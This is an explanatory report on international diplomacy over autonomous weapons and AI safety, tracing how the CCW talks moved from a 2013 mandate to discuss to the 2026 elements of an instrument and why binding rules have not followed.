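# Why technology issues reach international agendas quickly but seldom become binding rules

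## What lies between a place on the agenda and a binding rule?

When a new technology worries governments, they can often agree within months to talk about it. Agenda-setting means getting an international body to take up an issue for formal discussion, and it commits states to very little. A binding rule is an obligation under international law for the states that have consented to it, usually through a treaty. Talks can run for many years without producing one. In the meantime, governments often settle for voluntary commitments, which are declarations, principles or pledges without legal force.

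Talks on autonomous weapons have followed this pattern. In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, agreed to discuss the subject. In November 2026 the treaty's 128 parties gave a group of diplomats two more years to write a text. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties put off deciding whether that text will be binding.

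An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition depends on what the weapon does, so a drone, a ship or a gun turret can each be autonomous, and the same drone can fly one mission autonomously and the next under remote control. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, trace this functional definition to US military doctrine, from which campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross later adopted it. The diplomats in the CCW agreed on their own version in September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Read literally, it excludes a system that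 only destroys equipment. It also leaves unclear how loosely a sensor or computer can be connected to a weapon and still count as part of it.

### The steps of treaty-making

A treaty usually starts as an agenda item. Any member of an international body can normally propose an item, but the members then have to adopt the agenda. Where they decide by consensus, one participating state can hold up even the agenda by objecting. Løvold (2026), a critic of the outcome, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia did so on the first day of the November 2026 conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

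The next step is a mandate to discuss, which is an agreed instruction setting out what a group of diplomats may do. It typically sets the topic, the meeting days, the decision-making method and the deadline for a report. The states that have to agree on the mandate can refuse it, shorten it or add conditions. The work also needs money and a chair. In September 2025, three regional groups had no candidate to chair the CCW's annual meeting. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, then nominated Uganda's ambassador. The *Final report* (2025) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW records the condition that the meeting would last one day and hold no general debate.

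A mandate to negotiate authorizes diplomats to bargain over the wording of an agreement, and the talks on autonomous weapons have stalled without one. In a body that decides by consensus, any member can block a mandate. States that want to go ahead anyway can turn to the UN General Assembly, which votes, or call their own conference, but some of the governments they most want to bind may then not join.

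When negotiators finish a text, they adopt it. DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines adoption as the formal act that establishes a treaty's form and content. Under Article 9 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty that governs how states make treaties, adoption ordinarily requires the consent of every state that took part in drawing up the text. At an international conference, it requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority picks a different rule. A single state's power to block adoption therefore depends a good deal on the kind of meeting.

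Adopting a treaty does not bind any state, but afterward an unwilling government can usually keep only itself out. Each state decides whether to sign. If the treaty requires ratification, signing shows that a state is willing to continue the process, but not that it consents to be bound. A signatory must still in good faith avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency.

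Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. Many constitutions require the legislature to approve first, so a parliament can prevent its own country from joining. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must agree.

A treaty binds the states that have ratified it once it enters into force, and its own text sets the threshold for that. A new CCW protocol needs twenty consenting states, so states that stay out cannot easily block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, which gives each of them a veto. Several have never ratified, and the treaty is still not in force.

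The Vienna Convention itself took about 30 years to go from the first drafting work to entry into force. A UN commission had been preparing drafts for seventeen years when the General Assembly called for a conference in December 1966. The conference met in the spring of 1968 and 1969, adopted the text on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day. The convention needed 35 ratifications and entered into force on 27 January 1980. This last stage took more than ten years, even though the treaty did not limit any state's weapons.

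### What makes a rule binding

The title of a document settles little, since governments have called binding treaties conventions, protocols, agreements and charters. The Samoa Ombudsman's *Definition of key terms* (2022), which draws on a UN reference guide, gives four conditions for a treaty:

- The parties intend to create legal rights and duties.
- They are states or international organizations with the power to make treaties.
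- International law governs the agreement.
- The agreement is in writing.

The most important condition here is that governments intend to create a legal duty, because they can write nearly the same sentence with or without that intention. If they did intend it, a state that breaks the duty acts unlawfully. Other parties can demand that it stop, claim reparation or take countermeasures, and they can sue if the states involved have accepted a court's jurisdiction. These remedies do not guarantee compliance, and many binding rules are weakly enforced.

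A treaty binds only its parties, but customary law, which forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law, can bind states that never signed anything. Much of international humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war, is customary. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records the CCW expert group's 2017 agreement that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. The dispute since then has been over whether states need to add anything to that law.

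Under the UN Charter, General Assembly resolutions are usually recommendations. The Assembly can urge states to act but cannot order them to, except on matters such as the UN's own budget. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, quotes a resolution from that year that "calls upon" the CCW's parties to work towards completing their draft "with a view to future negotiation". A state could vote for that resolution and oppose negotiations the next year without breaking any law. The Assembly can still use resolutions to take procedural steps, as it did to convene the Vienna conference.

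Leaders or ministers issue a summit declaration at the end of a meeting. It may contain specific promises, but governments ordinarily do not intend it to be legally binding, no parliament ratifies it, and a new government can drop it at once. Breaking it has only political consequences. A company pledge is even further from a treaty, because companies cannot make treaties. The pledge may acquire legal effect inside a country, for instance if a regulator treats a broken public promise as deceiving consumers, or if a legislature writes the promise into a statute. Treaties also reach companies through national laws, which states pass to carry out the duties they have taken on.

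Delegations to the CCW had proposed most of this range by 2020. Digital Watch lists their options: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, a non-binding technical document that compiles existing law and good practice, and no new legal measures. The chair's summary noted that some of these could be combined. Adopting a declaration does not rule out a later treaty, but a government that wants to avoid a treaty may offer a declaration as a substitute.

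### The CCW and the verbs in its mandates

The CCW, which states adopted in 1980, is a framework treaty with general provisions in its main text and rules on particular weapons in separate protocols. It now has five protocols, including those on blinding laser weapons and explosive remnants of war, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins but can decline the others. A government that blocks talks on a new protocol is therefore blocking a rule that it could have declined to accept.

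The drafting takes place in the Group of Governmental Experts, or expert group, where government delegations rather than independent specialists make the decisions. Every CCW party can take part, and other states, international organizations and campaign groups can attend. The group has met since 2017, lately for ten days a year, and adopts its reports by consensus. It cannot make law or extend its own mandate. Those powers belong to the parties, whose main decision-making meeting, the Review Conference, takes place about every five years. The agenda for the November 2026 conference included the expert group's report and proposals for additional protocols. Between Review Conferences the parties meet annually, and they agreed on the 2013 and 2023 mandates at these annual meetings.

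Since every mandate needs consensus, its verb shows how far the least willing party was prepared to go.

| Verb | Where it appears | What it commits states to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss | 2013 mandate | Informal meetings and a report | Whether to write any rules |
| Consider and formulate | 2023 mandate | Writing "a set of elements of an instrument" | Whether an instrument follows, and of what kind |
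| Elaborate | 2026 mandate, for 2027 and 2028 | Drafting an instrument | Whether the instrument is binding |
| Negotiate | Proposal by seven states in October 2026, which did not pass | Bargaining over a protocol, with a draft due in 2027 | What the rules contain, and which states join |

The 2013 mandate led to three informal meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, which only had to produce reports. In 2023 the parties went further and asked the group for "elements" of an agreement, "without prejudging its nature". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Dutch mission in Geneva, calls this wording "a carefully crafted formula". Governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted none could both accept it. The group adopted its elements on 4 September 2026.

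Under the 2026 mandate, the group must draft an instrument and then, Jurist reports, recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The seven states had asked for a mandate that went further, with 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting. The word "elaborate" was added to the text in the last hours of the conference because Russia would not accept "negotiate".

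The verb alone does not determine whether a mandate is for a treaty; its object matters too. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted the resulting treaty. A convention is binding by design, whereas an "instrument" need not be. In Løvold's account of the final night, a late draft still contained "negotiate", but the object was now "an instrument", so the text was no longer a mandate for a treaty. Even the strongest version, to negotiate a protocol, would not have obliged any state to accept the result.

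### The norm life cycle

These procedures do not explain why governments come to want a rule. The standard explanation is the norm life cycle, which the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour, whether or not it is written into law.

In the first stage, emergence, people with strong convictions, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that a practice is wrong. If they win over enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted it. A cascade follows, in which governments join largely out of concern for their reputation among other states, even without much pressure at home. In the last stage, internalization, officials and soldiers take the norm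 for granted and comply without much argument.

The one-third figure is a rule of thumb from past cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink qualified it by noting that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. In their example, the campaign against anti-personnel landmines, about 60 states supported a ban by May 1997. France and Britain, which both produced mines, decided to support it in the middle of that year, and more than 120 states signed the treaty in December.

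Jurist cites a count by Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that support a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or are open to negotiating one. That is about half the UN's membership and well past the tipping point of a third, but the United States and Russia have not followed. One possible explanation is that the count overstates support for the norm, since being open to negotiations commits a state to much less than giving up a weapon does. Another is that the critical states are the ones still missing. A tipping point is also less useful in the CCW, because a mandate there needs the acquiescence of every state present.

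## How do technology issues reach international agendas so quickly?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots) launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. On 15 November, 206 days later, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold their first meeting on autonomous weapons. In *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, Sauer (2016) wrote that the subject had climbed the convention's agenda "with unprecedented speed". The pace later slowed, and Human Rights Watch's *Growing international movement against killer robots* (2017) contrasts the fast start with a process that observers had come to see as "aiming low and going slow".

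New issues tend to reach diplomats in a similar way. Specialists raise a problem, often for years and with little response, until a large organization with access to governments adopts it. The organization gives the problem a simple name and makes a simple demand, and a report, a stunt or an outside event attracts press coverage. Then a sympathetic government proposes a discussion, which other governments can accept without committing to anything. These later steps may take only months, and people who call the process quick usually leave out the years specialists spent raising the problem.

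### Autonomous weapons, 2009 to 2013

Academics began to warn about autonomous weapons in 2004, according to the political scientist Charli Carpenter's history of the issue on the blog Duck of Minerva. In 2009 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University, and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) to press for regulation. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) recounts that they sought support from the big disarmament groups but did not get it. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross both thought the subject too close to science fiction.

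A 2010 report by the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions did no better. The rapporteur is an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints. Sarah Knuckey, who had advised the rapporteur, recalled in Just Security's *Major New Step Forward For International Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2013) that governments mostly responded with silence.

Human Rights Watch changed its position in 2012. On 19 October, it and six other groups met in New York and agreed to set up a campaign, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. On 19 November, it and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page case for banning killer robots. When the campaign launched in April 2013, Human Rights Watch (2013) argued that the weapons had to be banned before investment and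 new military doctrine made them impossible to stop.

The launch was partly staged for the press. About 65 campaigners from 30 organizations came to a conference, and a talking "friendly" robot performed in Parliament Square, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London*. On 30 May the Human Rights Council debated a new report by Christof Heyns, by then special rapporteur. PAX, a Dutch peace organization in the coalition, counted at least 20 states that spoke. In October ICRAC presented a call for a ban signed by 272 scientists in 37 countries, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) noted coverage by TIME, NBC News and VICE. By mid-November, 44 countries had spoken publicly on the subject.

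The same UN office had raised autonomous weapons twice in three years, with very different results. The most obvious change in between was the campaign, but armed drones had also become a public controversy by 2013, and Carpenter thinks the perceived link between drones and autonomous weapons made a difference.

The CCW's parties agreed only to four days of talks. The coalition had wanted a ban on developing, producing and using the weapons, and Heyns had recommended national moratoria and a high-level panel to work out an international policy.

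### AI safety, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and millions of people who had never thought about AI policy were soon using it. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The institute had also published an open letter in 2015, in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned of an arms race in autonomous weapons.

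The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a second statement on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Eight days later the British government announced that it would host a summit on AI safety, and on 1 November representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park.

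This order of events does not prove that the letters caused the summit. The British government also wanted to make the country a center for AI safety work and might have called a meeting anyway.

| Issue | Date | Step | Days until the first dedicated meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 19 November 2012 | Human Rights Watch publishes its report | 540 |
| Autonomous weapons | 23 April 2013 | Campaign launch | 385 |
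| Autonomous weapons | 30 May 2013 | Human Rights Council debate | 348 |
| Autonomous weapons | 15 November 2013 | CCW mandate to discuss | 179 |
| Autonomous weapons | 13 May 2014 | CCW meeting opens | 0 |
| AI safety | 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 336 |
| AI safety | 22 March 2023 | Letter calling for a pause | 224 |
| AI safety | 30 May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | 155 |
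| AI safety | 7 June 2023 | Britain announces a summit | 147 |
| AI safety | 1 November 2023 | Summit opens | 0 |

How long each issue took to reach the agenda depends heavily on the starting point. The CCW mandate came about four years after ICRAC's founding and about nine years after the first academic warnings. For AI, counting from ChatGPT's release leaves out many years in which researchers wrote about extreme risks, as well as earlier diplomacy on AI in general. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles on AI in 2019.

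The two cases also show that some steps in the usual route are optional. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen point out that no dramatic event preceded the campaign on autonomous weapons, so the campaigners had to create their own occasions. AI safety had an obvious trigger but no equivalent of Human Rights Watch, and the companies' own leaders gave the warning much of its authority. In each case, though, one government could put the issue before the others. France was chairing the CCW's annual meeting, and Britain could invite whomever it liked to its own summit. The more demanding request failed in both cases, as no leading AI laboratory announced the six-month pause and the CCW's parties did not adopt Heyns's moratoria.

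### Why opponents agree to talk

On Monday, 11 November 2013, the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel proposed a three-day informal meeting on autonomous weapons. By Friday the parties had accepted the idea and added a day, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013). Any of the 117 parties could have stopped it. The United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not object, though the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013) lists all six as advanced in developing such weapons.

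The terms required very little of the participants. Arms Control Today's *Meeting Set to Discuss Autonomous Arms* (2013) explains that the subject was "questions related to emerging technologies" and that the chair would write the report "under his own responsibility", so the participants did not have to approve it. When the magazine asked Ambassador Simon-Michel where the process might lead, he replied that it was too early to say, which both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept.

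A consensus rule makes talks harder to finish, but it can make them easier to start because every state has a veto. A state that expects to oppose a treaty can let the discussion begin and still refuse each later mandate. In a body that decides by majority vote, the same state has more reason to resist at the start, since a majority may later take the issue further than it wants.

Refusing to talk, however, carries some risk. Other governments had already taken landmines and cluster munitions out of the CCW and written treaties without several of the main military powers. The Human Rights Council had started its own debate on autonomous weapons, and the campaign said it would support action in any forum. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors who opposed a ban, objected to giving UN human rights officials a leading role. In Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*,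 they argued that standards would carry more weight if they came from discussions among the states developing the technology. A government that shared this view had good reason to prefer the CCW, where those states were members and could block what they disliked. Governments seldom admit to such calculations, so this explanation rests more on their incentives than on their statements.

It also helped that most autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so few governments had an arsenal to protect or soldiers who relied on it. As late as 2016, according to Sauer, no government was vigorously defending their development, and only Israel and the United States had argued that they might have benefits. Sauer suggests that the parties also wanted to show that the CCW could still act after its talks on cluster munitions collapsed in 2011.

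A summit by invitation requires even less of its guests. The British government did not need an existing body to approve an agenda or a mandate before holding one, and a guest could attend for two days, decline to sign the closing declaration and leave with no obligations. A guest that stayed away would have left others to shape the first discussion.

### How leading organizations choose their issues

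Most problems are never formally proposed for an international agenda. *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, 2011) compared two weapons that large campaigns had opposed, landmines and blinding lasers, with two that they had not, depleted uranium ammunition and autonomous weapons. All four had critics, but Carpenter argued that large campaigns formed only against the weapons that the best-connected organizations in the field had decided to work on.

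Political scientists call these organizations gatekeepers. In disarmament, Carpenter identifies the main ones as Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. They have access to officials and links to many smaller groups, which tend to join a cause once a gatekeeper commits to it. If the gatekeepers decline, a cause can have devoted supporters for years while hardly anyone in government hears of it.

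In *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014) ran focus groups with people who worked on human security, meaning the protection of individuals rather than states, to learn how gatekeepers decide. The participants mentioned the person promoting an issue, the organization that might adopt it, the political climate, the nature of the issue and relations within the network of organizations. When they judged particular candidate issues, they talked most consistently about the issue's own features and relations within the network. These findings rest on professionals' own explanations of their choices, which may not fully match how they make them.

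Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes* (2014) added case studies, including the campaigns to ban autonomous weapons and infant male circumcision and to make amends to civilians harmed in lawful attacks. In 2009, Carpenter had asked disarmament professionals why they were ignoring autonomous weapons. One said, "You don't need a norm for science fiction," and they also pointed to more serious threats in existing wars.

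Yet the severity of a threat does not predict attention very well. In the Duck of Minerva post, Carpenter lists depleted uranium, "pain weapons" and fuel-air explosives, which ignite a cloud of fuel, among the weapons that attracted less advocacy than landmines or robots. Public familiarity does not predict attention reliably either. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter summarizes the book and asks why campaigners chose a weapon that did not exist over remotely piloted drones, which the public already knew about. This selection distorts any estimate of how quickly issues reach diplomatic agendas. An average that covers only the issues that got there will be too short, because it leaves out those still waiting.

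Events beginning in 2011 provided an unplanned test of the gatekeeper theory. In an article published in February 2011, Carpenter had used autonomous weapons as an example of a neglected issue. Human Rights Watch took up the cause in 2012, and by May 2013, 29 organizations had joined the campaign. According to Carpenter, the change began with a speech by the president of the Red Cross in September 2011 and accelerated when Human Rights Watch published its report.

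Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen dispute this. They studied six disarmament campaigns, using links between the groups' websites, interviews with campaigners and the career histories of staff. They found the same few dozen people and organizations moving from one campaign to the next, starting a new one when an old one wound down. They don't consider the Red Cross speech much of a call to action, since it also mentioned that autonomous weapons might reduce civilian casualties. At Human Rights Watch, an internal memo on the subject circulated for about a year "with no particular urgency". Then Article 36, a small British group founded by two veterans of the cluster munitions campaign, publicly called for a ban in March 2012. Human Rights Watch acted soon afterward, they think partly to avoid losing control of the issue.

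The dates give them some support. According to Carpenter, nine organizations joined the steering committee within a month of the Human Rights Watch report, but the campaigners say seven of the nine had agreed to form the coalition a month before it came out. Human Rights Watch was one of the seven, so its backing may still have been decisive, but the dates undermine the idea that a gatekeeper acted first and the others followed.

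A gatekeeper's support is not always enough. On 14 November 2013, the day before the CCW's parties accepted talks on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch (2013) told them that it had been asking "for several years" for a mandate to discuss incendiary weapons. The organization and the forum were the same as for autonomous weapons, and the harm from incendiary weapons was far better documented. But governments had something to lose by discussing them, because armed forces already had these weapons and the talks would have covered amendments to an existing protocol.

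### Whether a dramatic frame slows the drafting

ICRAC's founders had wanted regulation, which would have meant long technical arguments about degrees of autonomy, but Human Rights Watch and its partners wanted a ban on "killer robots". Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen credit the term to Jody Williams, who had won a Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines. It had an immediate effect on the press. During launch week, Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) observed that the two words were enough to evoke chaos and destruction, and compared the image to Isaac Asimov's fiction.

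Critics of this approach say that what gets an issue onto an agenda can later make rules harder to write. Rosert and Sauer call the term "a double-edged sword". News stories about the talks routinely carry a picture of the Terminator, and opponents of a ban can reply that such machines do not exist and that discussing them is premature. The breadth of the 2013 mandate also caused trouble. It covered a whole area of technology, so nobody had to define an autonomous weapon before agreeing to discuss one. Anderson and Waxman warned that year that it would be hard to tell an autonomous weapon from a highly automated one. The expert group did not agree on its own characterization of such weapons until September 2026, almost thirteen years after the mandate.

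The criticism is partly right, but it conflates several things. A dramatic name helped the issue in 2013, but the gatekeepers had earlier turned it down because, they said, it was too futuristic. Blinding lasers had the same problem in the 1970s, when diplomats classed them as future weapons and, as Rosert and Sauer recount, they seemed less urgent than napalm. The mandate's vague wording came from a diplomat who needed 117 governments to accept it. The campaign would have preferred a mandate to negotiate a ban.

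The frame also cannot account for most of the delay. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions had photographs of victims and weapons that anyone could recognize, and the CCW still failed to ban either weapon. Critics of the statement on extinction from AI similarly complained that it distracted governments from existing harms, such as biased decisions by algorithms. It is hard to say whether the statement slowed any drafting, because the summits did not set out to draft law.

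Defenders of the campaign reply that without its warnings about killer robots, there would have been no talks at all. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2020 that before the campaign, no government had considered the questions or met others to discuss them. The first part of that claim is too strong, because the US Defense Department issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012. The second part fits the record, since the 2014 meeting was the first that governments had devoted to the subject. Even Rosert and Sauer, who think the campaign chose the wrong strategy, report that almost all governments credit civil society with putting autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda. Sauer is a member of ICRAC, which belongs to the coalition, but the silence that followed the 2010 UN report also supports this view.

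This is good evidence that the campaign mattered, but weaker evidence that the name did. ICRAC spent three years offering governments a more sober proposal without success, but it lacked the staff, contacts and reputation of Human Rights Watch. No large organization tried the sober version, so it is impossible to know whether it would have worked.

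## What have the talks on autonomous weapons produced since 2013?

Between May 2014 and September 2026, diplomats spent about 111 scheduled meeting days on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They agreed on eleven general principles in 2019 and on a longer set of "elements of an instrument" on 4 September 2026. Neither text is binding. For the first 81 of those days, the diplomats had no instruction to draft the elements of an agreement.

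| Period | Mandate | Meeting days | What states agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Discuss the subject informally | 14 | Setting up a formal expert group |
| 2017–2019 | Explore options and recommend some | 22 | Eleven guiding principles |
| 2020–2021 | Develop a "normative and operational framework" | 25 | No substantive conclusions |
| 2022–2023 | Consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" | 20 | A short report on limiting how forces use such weapons |
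| 2024–2026 | Consider and formulate "elements of an instrument" | 30 | The elements |

### From informal meetings to eleven principles

The main result of the informal meetings was a procedural decision by the CCW's Fifth Review Conference in December 2016 to replace them with the expert group. The group then lost half of its first year because governments had not paid their contributions to the convention, and the session planned for August 2017 could not take place.

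Delegates from 88 states met in August 2018. UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*, an account by a British association that supports the UN, reports that their only recommendation was to continue under the same mandate. Their report also listed ten possible guiding principles. In 2019 delegates added an eleventh, on the interaction between people and machines, and the CCW's parties endorsed the full list that November.

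The first principle is that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still relied on it six years later in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025). Other principles are that people remain accountable for decisions to use a weapon, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that forces should operate these systems within a responsible chain of human command. States should also review new weapons for legality, protect them against hacking and theft, and assess risks during design and testing. The remaining principles are mostly cautions to negotiators, for instance against describing the technology as if it were human or hampering its civilian uses.

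A government could endorse all eleven principles without giving up any weapon it had or planned. The principles do not describe what an autonomous weapon is or list any that are forbidden. States did agree not to try to shift blame onto software, and later drafts repeat that point almost word for word.

### The 2021 conference and the mandate to draft

The group's next task was to turn the principles into a "normative and operational framework", which could mean anything from a treaty to a manual. The pandemic cut the 2020 talks to five days. In 2021 the group met for twenty days, and the year's last session ended in early December without agreed conclusions.

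The Sixth Review Conference opened the following week. Many governments had hoped it would authorize negotiations, but it instead kept the group going, with a new mandate to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures by consensus (United Nations, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022).

Supporters of a treaty responded partly by organizing outside the Geneva talks. In October 2022, 70 states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly. The Geneva group managed to produce a short substantive report in May 2023, in which states accepted that they should limit the targets of such weapons and the duration, area and scale of their operation. That November the parties adopted the mandate to formulate elements of an instrument. They first planned the work for 2024 and 2025, according to Digital Watch, and later added ten days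 in 2026.

### The chair's drafts

Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the talks in all three years. At the second session of 2024, the ambassador proposed working from a "rolling text", a draft the chair rewrites after each round of comments. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version from 26 November 2024, three updates in the spring of 2025 and further revisions that September. For the final year, the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists six more texts from the chair before the final report.

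*Rolling text* (2025), by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), shows in its version of 18 December 2025 how far the work had come before the last round of negotiations. It has five parts: a characterization of the weapons, a restatement of existing law, prohibitions and requirements of human control, precautions before deployment, and rules on responsibility. According to a note at the top, "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

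The third part contains most of the practical rules. Forces would have to keep an autonomous weapon under a responsible chain of command and be able to switch it off in time, or build in a mechanism that disables it. They would also have to limit the types of targets, the length of the operation, the area and the number of attacks it can carry out by itself. The system could not significantly change its own mission parameters, including through machine learning while in operation, without human intervention.

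Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, describes the chair's changes to the text. The chair had moved the requirement of human control from the part on existing law to the part on rules specific to autonomous weapons, removed a definition of "lethal", and put "identify" back into the characterization, beside "select and engage". The last change worried some observers because a weapon would now have to perform all three functions to count as autonomous. A manufacturer might then argue that its product was not autonomous because an operator had described the targets in advance. The chair had added a sentence to rule out that argument, but the observers doubted that it was enough.

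The parties went through the text again in March 2026, and the chair issued a new version in June and a draft final report in July. Three rounds of consultations followed in August. When the last session opened on 31 August, the chair told delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The UN produces these transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, but they show much of the final bargaining.

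### What states agreed on, and what they still dispute

No government in the talks denies that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Russia, which opposes new rules, told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference in September 2026 that the law is "fully applicable" and that it sees no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions, according to the transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Supporters of a treaty can cite this principle as its starting point, while opponents can cite it as the reason not to write one.

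Most states also came to accept the two-tier approach, under which they would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Spain told the preparatory meeting that many delegations had supported the idea at first and all of them did by the end. In the December draft, though, the first tier covers only weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise be used lawfully. Existing law already forbids all of these, so the agreement on two tiers is mostly about structure.

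The ICRC and campaigners want the first tier to go further. Just before the last session, the ICRC (2026) recommended that states ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and limit all others to targets that are military by nature. The December draft contains no ban on targeting people. It lists confining the weapons to "military objects" within a defined perimeter, but only as one of several ways to ensure human control.

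Delegations found it harder to agree on a phrase for the human role. For much of the process the draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In March 2026 the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations objected that this would not protect civilians. By September the wording was "control and human judgement", in which "human" no longer describes the control. Stop Killer Robots told the meeting that the text as a whole still recognized control as something people exercise. Italy later added that, under the agreed elements, people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly".

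According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, Türkiye's delegate said that the phrase on control and human judgement creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. A government that wants an operator to approve each attack and one that wants only to approve the mission beforehand could therefore both accept the wording.

The characterization raised similar problems, and before the report was adopted the chair read an interpretation into the record. Under that interpretation, a system is judged by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. This narrows a gap in the agreed wording, which refers to loss of life, because a drone that can kill people is covered even when its operators send it to destroy a radar.

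The chair also explained that a system still counts as autonomous if officers choose only a category of target, such as a type of vehicle, and the system decides which ones to attack. Officers who order an attack on a particular formation, by contrast, have chosen a specific group of targets. Colombia asked that future work build on these explanations as well as on the report. Other states may not feel bound by the explanations, since they come from the chair and not from the adopted text.

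### What the last week removed

In the first days of the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one, because "anything less would undo the progress" of twelve years. States adopted a weaker text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted that widely supported provisions be weakened. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

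The transcripts show more exactly where some of the changes came from. The origin of others is less certain because the chair took the hardest paragraphs into closed evening sessions.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | By the end of the session | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful systems | States "shall refrain" | Deleted | Delegations that rejected "shall", which the chair did not name |
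| Systems with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Missing, according to Brazil | The United States objected; Russia wanted different wording |
| Inherently unlawful systems | "Prohibited in all circumstances" | Apparently "must not" | Russia, with some support from India |
| Legal review of modified systems | States "should" review them | Missing, according to France | The United States and Russia |
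| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" | The United States had refused "human control" |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Deleted | Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among those responsible |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | Deleted | Human Rights Watch names the same two |

The first deletion in the table was probably the most important. A rule on manufacture and transfer can keep a weapon out of a force's arsenal, whereas a rule on use applies only when the force wants to fight with it. According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 3 September, the chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and that the weaker "should" might have cast doubt on duties that states already had. The chair removed the whole paragraph and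 suggested that it could return in later negotiations.

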